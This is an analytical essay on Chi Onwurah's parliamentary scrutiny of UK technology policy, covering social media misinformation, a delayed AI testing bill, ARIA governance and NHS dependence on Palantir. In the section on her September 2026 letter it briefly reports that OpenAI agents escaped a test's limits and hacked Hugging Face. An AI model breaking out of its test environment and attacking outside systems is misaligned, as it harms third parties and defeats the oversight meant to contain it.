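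Onwurah went a little further than her colleagues when she presented the report to the Commons. The committee had written that regulating technology alone was "not sufficient", but she said, drawing on her time at Ofcom, that it "does not work" (statement republished in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media*, 2025). She wanted principles that would outlast any particular technology. Yet several of the recommendations are about particular technologies, including permanent watermarks and a prominent reset button on the home page. A principle such as transparency may last for decades, but regulators eventually have to turn it into specific requirements for what companies display.

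### Would demotion have worked?

The committee tried to avoid Colvile's censorship problem by asking platforms to show false posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. It also wrote that neither governments nor companies should be "arbiters of truth". Under this plan, mostly fact-checkers would still have to decide what is false. They could easily have judged the false name given for the Southport killer, because the police denied it the next day. But the name had already had millions of impressions by then, so demoting the posts would have slowed the rumour without preventing it. The killer's religion was harder to check, because the police did not publish it and a fact-checker would have known no more than anyone else.

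Meta already reduced the visibility of posts that its fact-checkers had marked as misleading, so the method is workable. X relied more on Community Notes, which users write to add context to each other's posts. A study of 1,060 posts from five accounts that had spread harmful or misleading claims during the riots found notes on about one post (0.1%). The committee complained that both companies had since weakened their approach to moderation. This is good evidence for Onwurah's general case, because a company can drop a voluntary protection whenever it becomes inconvenient.

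The evidence that algorithms caused the violence is less solid. The committee found "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including recommendation algorithms, played a key part, but it also admitted that it lacked the data to measure the problem. Onwurah told MPs much the same and attributed the lack of data partly to the companies' secrecy. A witness from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants asked whether anyone would have blamed the pigeons when they carried messages. Unlike pigeons, however, recommendation algorithms determine which messages reach the most people.

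Some groups had opposed this approach before the committee reported. The Free Speech Union argued in written evidence that fears about misinformation resembled a "moral panic", and preferred counterspeech and digital literacy. Big Brother Watch's *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) called on the government to uphold the law online while protecting free expression and privacy. Onwurah acknowledged in *The Online Safety Act must go further* that the Act had left out "legal but harmful" content partly because of worries about free expression and who defines truth.

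### What the government accepted

Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections* reports that, by the committee's own count, the government accepted almost all the committee's conclusions but rejected almost all its recommendations. *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, by the law firm Wiggin, describes the government's October 2025 response as containing much discussion but few commitments. Ministers refused new legislation on generative AI and pointed to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They also declined to take further measures on advertising, saying that such measures should not unduly undermine its value to the creative industries and other businesses.

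Ofcom and the government both argued that existing powers were enough, as MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) reported. They had a reasonable case for waiting, because many parts of the Act had not been in force during the riots and nobody had seen how it worked in a crisis. A minister had told the committee that the Act would have made a "real" difference by letting Ofcom insist on the removal of illegal posts. That is probably true of calls to attack a mosque, but not of the false name, which people could lawfully repeat if they believed it. Ofcom confirmed that the Act was not designed to deal with such misinformation.

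In May 2026 the committee tried again, writing to ask the government to return to the 2025 report. Onwurah said it was "not acceptable" that social media companies were neither accountable for the harms nor responsible for preventing them (quoted in Beyond the Vote, 2026).

### The missing AI bill

Labour had also planned a bill that would have required AI developers to submit their most powerful models for testing, but ministers delayed it. Onwurah pressed for the bill in 2025. In a Commons debate that December, she again raised Ofcom's reluctance to regulate the internet and said large companies had then taken over most of it. She added that the technology secretary had promised her committee to legislate where needed but had not committed to an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

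The lesson she drew from the internet does not quite support the bill, because she was complaining about the dominance of a few companies, and compulsory testing does little to reduce that. It could even increase their dominance if small developers had to pay for the same tests as OpenAI, which was Colvile's point about moderation. Limiting the duty to the most powerful models would avoid most of this problem. The better argument for testing is that a dangerous model can do damage however many competitors its maker has.

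Onwurah's support for open-source AI deals with dominance more directly. In June 2025 she wrote that it offers "a mechanism for scrutiny", helps start-ups and encourages countries to cooperate. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, outside researchers can run it on their own machines and look for faults without asking permission. But they may still not know what data it was trained on. Users can strip out its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Her committee's transparency principle would give public authorities and independent researchers access to a model's training data and safeguards without giving the model to everyone.

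### The letter of September 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements. In the letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what companies had to report after such an incident and why the government was confident in the tests companies ran before release. The headline of an article she published that month began "We must legislate", a strong sign that she favours statutory requirements.

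She then turned to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chaired ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and intended to keep the ARIA post. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and when a conflict would be too serious to manage by having him stand aside from particular decisions.

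Her sharpest question was about recusal. Clifford could leave the room while ARIA discussed a grant that affected Anthropic, but he might still know which unpublished ideas the agency was backing. Onwurah did not accuse him of passing on such information. In the government's defence, few people understand advanced AI well and many of them work for the companies, so a strict ban on such people would leave ARIA with fewer candidates. But that supports letting industry experts advise the agency more strongly than it supports letting a company's lobbyist chair it.

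### The case for waiting

At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026) put this to lawyers in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but such training is unlikely to be a crime. Getty Images had to drop its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright therefore gives the British public little protection from models that companies train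 in California.

There are better reasons to hesitate. The leading developers are mostly American, and the AI Security Institute depends on their goodwill for access to their models, which it might lose if Parliament passed a clumsy law. Parliament might also write rules that go out of date quickly, as Onwurah's committee said had happened with the Online Safety Act. And companies would find a shared international standard harder to avoid than a British one. Burnham told the United Nations in September that he wanted a single set of global principles, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported.

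But Donald Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, so agreement may take a long time. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before release. Relying on goodwill is also risky, because a company can withdraw it just when a test might embarrass it. A narrow law on access and incident reporting would deal with that problem, and lawmakers would not have to predict what the next models will look like.

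As of early December 2026, no UK statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. General laws, such as those on copyright and data protection, apply to AI, and the Online Safety Act covers some of its uses. Barker (2026) reports in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham now says AI is at a "tipping point" where it could cause significant harm, and has promised to push for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. His view of the danger is now closer to Onwurah's, but he has not yet produced the bill.

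### A smaller remit

Onwurah has also lost some of her formal power to press him. With the science department gone, her committee's official remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) described this as a return to the committee's remit before 2023. Most of the old department's work now falls to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, another Labour MP.

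In October, Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. His committee opened a long-term inquiry that will propose new rules and examine the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

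Byrne's view that companies should not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control" is close to Onwurah's, so she has gained an ally with a larger remit. But his committee, rather than hers, is now mainly responsible for scrutinising the department's work on any legislation.

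## The British state's dependence on a few technology suppliers

The British government buys much of its technology from the companies it is trying to regulate. Relying on a supplier that is too costly or difficult to replace is usually called vendor lock-in, and Onwurah argues that a state locked in to a few foreign suppliers cannot set its own digital policy. Suppose ministers wanted patients to approve each research use of their hospital records. If only one company could make the necessary software changes, the policy would depend on that company's price and timetable.

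In March 2026 Chi Onwurah opened a Commons debate on technology sovereignty (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The term roughly means a state's ability to run and change essential technology without depending on decisions made abroad. Three weeks later she wrote to the minister, Kanishka Narayan, with questions he had not fully answered, the first of which was about Big Tech's power and democratic accountability (Onwurah, 2026).

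### What dependence can cost

Onwurah expects lock-in to bring "more expensive and worse services" over time, as Khalili reported in *Palantir Contracts Have Become ‘An Unacceptable Point of Weakness,’ UK Politicians Warn*. For example, a department might pay £40 million a year for software when a rival offers the same for £30 million, but moving would cost £50 million. Switching would save only £40 million over a four-year contract, so the department would stay. A supplier who can work this out has little reason to cut the price.

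Dependence also keeps rivals small, because a company that never wins public contracts has less money to improve its product and no public customer to cite when it bids for the next contract. Onwurah made this point about competition in Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, where she also warned that a dominant supplier gives attackers a single point of failure. She told Khalili that an entrenched supplier might threaten to withhold its service. A supplier seems unlikely to do this as a commercial tactic, since it would frighten its other customers, but it might have no choice if its own government ordered it to cut off the service.

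Foreign governments can also demand data. The US Cloud Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a legal order, obtain data that a US company controls, even if the servers are in London. In July 2025 Onwurah questioned Louis Mosley, who runs the British and European business of Palantir, an American data-analysis company that began in intelligence and military work. She asked whether any foreign government could legally access or seize NHS data. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Mosley replied that hospitals control who sees their data, and she told him he had "not quite answered the question". He added that the data sits in Amazon's London data centres and that nobody outside Britain can open it. His answers leave open whether a US court could order an American company to hand over the data, though Palantir could argue that the data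 is under the hospitals' control rather than its own.

The objection to Palantir's values is harder to assess. Reuters reported that the committee found a "clear mismatch with UK values" and cited the company's work for the US authorities. *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract* (Clark, 2026) reports that the committee also wrote that its opposition was "not ideologically motivated". The lock-in argument would apply equally to any supplier, whatever its values, so the committee did not need the argument about values to make its case.

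Much of the anger concerns Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder and chairman. He told students in 2023 that the NHS "makes people sick", according to Gizmodo's *Palantir Systems’ Potential for Enshittification Has Become an ‘Unacceptable’ Risk*. Mosley said Thiel was speaking for himself and that the chief executive, Alex Karp, admires the NHS. Thiel's opinions are weak evidence of how Palantir's software affects patients, but they can make doctors less willing to use it. The British Medical Association voted in 2025 to call Palantir an unacceptable partner. Onwurah argued that distrust makes change harder when so many staff are already burned out, according to The Guardian's *MP rejects Palantir’s claims that criticism of NHS England deal*.

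Mosley's best reply was that Palantir supports elected governments within the law and does not choose among their policies. This is close to Onwurah's view of who should decide policy. But it is a promise from the company, and a government that could easily change supplier would not have to rely on that promise.

### What the committee found

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) cites a government figure of more than £26 billion a year for public sector spending on digital technology. Nobody seems to know in much detail where the money goes. Emily Middleton, a senior official, told the committee of "serious fragmentation" across departments. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State said past attempts to map the spending took so long that officials did not want to repeat them every year. The committee also doubted the government's claim that digitisation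 could save £45 billion a year, and listed such hype among the barriers to reform.

Lock-in was another barrier. The committee named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and found ministers "worryingly comfortable" with depending on them. Palantir concerned it most. It did not criticise the quality of the company's products, and it pointed out that other firms could do the same work. The recommendations, which Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* sets out most fully, included that the government should:

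- use the 2027 break clause in Palantir's main NHS contract, publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026, and either build a replacement or find a UK-owned supplier
- write a strategy to end lock-in, with targets for using more suppliers
- require public bodies to put open-source software, whose code anyone may read and adapt, ahead of proprietary products
- make departments spend a minimum share of their technology budgets on UK-owned start-ups and smaller firms
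- define technology sovereignty and explain how it would protect citizens' data if the US used the Cloud Act

### From £1 to £330 million

The contract with the break clause is for the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects information that hospitals keep in separate systems. Staff scheduling an operation may need to check the patient's needs in one system and free operating theatres in another. The platform shows staff both sets of information without copying everything into one national database, as Powell explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026). Each hospital trust has its own version and controls the data in it. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, has another version for planning. Hospitals remove names and NHS numbers from data before sharing it with NHS England.

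Palantir's work for the NHS began during the pandemic. Mosley told MPs that Downing Street called in technology companies in February 2020 and read out a list of needs that included "aggregating data". Palantir offered to do it free for three months. The NHS paid £1 because the payment system needed a figure. According to Clark, the NHS then gave the company about £60 million of Covid-era contracts without competition. In November 2023 a consortium led by Palantir won the Federated Data Platform contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England says it awarded this contract competitively, but by then Palantir had spent more than three years learning how NHS data worked, largely at public expense.

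Mosley defended the £1 deal as "try before you buy", comparing it to a newspaper subscription with cheap first issues. Onwurah answered that smaller firms cannot afford to give their services away. She is right, and the effect outlasts the discount because the company also gains experience from the trial. But in February 2020 the government had no time for a long tender, and turning down free help would have been hard to defend. Continuing to award contracts without competition after the trial was a more avoidable mistake.

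Mosley rated the technical risk of the NHS being locked in to the platform as "extremely low". The data is in open formats, the NHS owns the logic that its analysts write, and much of the code is in common languages such as Python. Onwurah, speaking as an engineer, asked what the NHS would take with it if it left. Mosley agreed that it would take the data and the logic but would need a substitute for the platform's connections to its existing systems. Making those connections is much of the platform's purpose. Each hospital has its own mixture of old software, some of it so old that staff have to type decisions from the platform back in by hand. Mosley's estimate may be fair for the data, but it looks too low for the whole system.

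HMRC, the tax authority, reached a similar position without any free trial. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year, £472 million contract with AWS, the only bidder, according to Computer Weekly. That is about £47 million a year, almost exactly the most the NHS would pay Palantir annually. HMRC had no competing offer to judge the price against, and the contract delays the next round of bidding until 2036. The single bid does not prove that anyone shut rivals out, since they may have thought the work unprofitable.

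Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, considers Microsoft the larger problem. City AM's *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem* argues that AWS at least had to bid, whereas much of Microsoft's position requires no tender. Departments already run on its office software and older infrastructure, and its licences make leaving very expensive. The Labour MP Samantha Niblett said in Digital Health's *MPs call for NHS to rely on UK tech firms* that the government spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in the first five months of its current arrangement with the company. That is nearly six times the maximum value of Palantir's NHS contract, although some of the £1.9 billion may have been paid in advance.

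McCluggage is clearly right about the money, but the committee still had a decent reason to start with Palantir, because preventing lock-in is cheaper than undoing it. Its NHS platform is only a few years old and had a break clause coming up, while civil servants have spent decades building habits and documents around Microsoft's products.

### The case for keeping Palantir

Mosley accused the committee of putting "the politics of the playground" before public services and said the technology was proven to deliver more NHS operations, according to AJ Bell's *UK urged to end NHS contract with US AI firm Palantir*. Marsden (2026) reported in *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* that some MPs and medics dispute the platform's value and efficacy. If the benefits are real, rushing to replace the platform to make the government more independent could delay patients' operations.

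Onwurah supports digital technology and AI in public services. Her complaints to The Guardian were about transparency, value for money, data security and lock-in. These mostly concern the terms on which the NHS buys software, which might be improved without changing supplier. Mosley himself said that a useful service creates a kind of dependency and that governments should manage it through the contract.

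Ministers have also defended Palantir's military work. The defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs in February 2026 that its software supports operational planning. He said a Conservative government had signed a three-year agreement in 2022 because faster decisions were becoming more important, including in Ukraine (Westminster Brief, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). The committee later asked the ministry to explain why it had awarded Palantir a £240 million contract without competition. If the 2022 agreement had made Palantir the obvious choice, the award fits the pattern the committee was complaining about.

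Departments have left Palantir before. Mosley told MPs that the Cabinet Office had exported its data from a Palantir system for tracking goods at the border, "seamlessly" as far as he knew. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on the committee who had designed such systems for 40 years, had heard that Palantir resisted the shutdown. Palantir has also lost its contract for the Homes for Ukraine scheme, according to Tech Policy Press' *Palantir's UK troubles expose the limits of free tech deals*. Moving hospitals across England off Palantir would be much harder than moving one department that uses it for one purpose.

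### Would a British supplier be easier to leave?

Buying from British companies would be more likely to change who benefits than to end lock-in. How hard it is to leave a supplier depends on data formats, connections, staff training and the contract, and a British company can make all of these as awkward as a foreign one can. Foreign companies may also buy British firms, as Google did in 2014 when it bought DeepMind, then a London start-up. Some of the benefits of using a foreign supplier also stay in Britain. Mosley said a quarter of Palantir's staff work in Britain and that it had paid HMRC almost £1 billion in five years, largely through its workforce.

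A British supplier would mainly help prevent access to data under foreign law, and only if the rest of the system were British too. If the supplier rented servers from AWS, as Palantir does for the NHS, an American company would still hold the data. Encryption could reduce that risk if only the NHS held the keys, but software usually has to decrypt data to work on it.

Open source deals with lock-in more directly. If the NHS had the right to use and change the code, it could hire another company to maintain it when the first raised its prices. Open Rights Group's *Tech Giants and Giant slayers Digital Sovereignty and the Digital Commons* (2026) presents shared public software as a route to sovereignty. But a department that outsources all its engineers can still become dependent on the contractor, because none of its own staff understand the code. The committee's call for more skilled staff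 may therefore matter as much as its preference for open source. A minimum spend on small British firms would give buyers more choice in future, but it could raise costs if departments bought worse products to meet the target.

The committee wanted the government to define sovereignty before spending money on it. When the Commons discussed the committee's work in July 2026, one speaker complained that there were so many definitions that businesses could not tell what ministers would buy on a sovereign basis. Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* reports that the technology secretary had told the committee the day before that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier AI models, chips and computing power. Developing all three would be very expensive. Britain could build a replacement for the NHS platform far more easily than it could build a chip industry, so a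 definition that covers everything from servers to scheduling software would not help ministers choose.

### What the government agreed to do

McCluggage told Computer Weekly in June that select committees "shine a light; they don't drive change", and he expected no more than a handful of the recommendations to become policy soon. The government replied in October. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) describes the reply as follows.

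| Subject | Government's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy against lock-in | Agreed to write one, to build internal capacity and use more open standards | Accepted |
| Old computer systems | Promised a plan by the end of 2026 for a dedicated taskforce | Accepted |
| Break clause in the NHS contract | Neither committed to using it nor ruled it out | Left open |
| Palantir's access to patient data | Gave more detail on which engineers have access and said privacy notices were up to date | Partly answered |
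| Annual spending figures by department | Said its financial systems could not produce them and it would consider improvements "over time" | Declined for now |
| Naming bodies with poor data hygiene | Refused | Declined |
| A more senior Chief Digital Officer | Did not engage with the proposal | Not answered |

The promise on open standards falls short of the preference for open source that the committee wanted. An open standard is a published format that any supplier can use, which makes data easier to move, but the software that reads the data can still belong to one company. Palantir already supports open standards for health data, but the NHS would still have to replace its connections if it stopped using Palantir.

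Onwurah welcomed the promised strategy, pressed ministers to use the break clause and complained that they could not show where the money was going. The missing figures affect lock-in because the government cannot set sensible targets for using more suppliers without knowing how much each one receives. Her later remark that ministers could not say how much they spent on IT is slightly overstated, because they have an overall estimate of £26 billion but lack the annual breakdown.

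She made that remark on 13 November, during the worldwide failure of Microsoft's Outlook email. In the same Science and Technology Committee statement, she warned that dependency could endanger security, the economy and public services. The outage was good evidence for her argument about single points of failure, but it did not show that a foreign power could shut off the technology Britain depends on.

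A British email company with as many customers could have caused the same disruption. Using two suppliers would help somewhat. If each supplier failed once a year, the government would have twice as many outages, each affecting half as many departments. The total time lost would be the same, but departments that were still working could cover for the others.

### The decision on the break clause

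On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir would keep the NHS contract for two more years, until March 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid "being locked into any single technology", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*. The next tender will favour open standards and leave more room for British technology. Foreign companies can bid, though Frith did not say whether Palantir could. Ministers accepted much of the committee's reasoning about lock-in but rejected its main recommendation.

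Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated the contract's end date, while Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected that ministers could have ended it sooner. A review had reportedly concluded that nobody could practically replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, had already pointed out that Palantir did not need to be replaced that quickly, because the contract obliges it to help with the transition for up to 24 months after termination.

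He was right that the four-month deadline was a poor argument. But if ministers had used the break clause and all 24 months of support, Palantir could still have been running parts of the platform in March 2029. The main difference is that after a termination, the company's job until then would have been to hand over the work, whereas under an extension it can keep connecting hospitals and making itself harder to replace.

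The timetable is also tight. Formal procurement will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, so unless it starts by September, it will finish after the current contract is due to end. The winner would then have to connect the hospitals. The contract's original terms allow extensions until 2031, and a government with no replacement ready would be tempted to use them. An independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, will deliver its final report in 2029, probably too late to influence what the NHS buys next.
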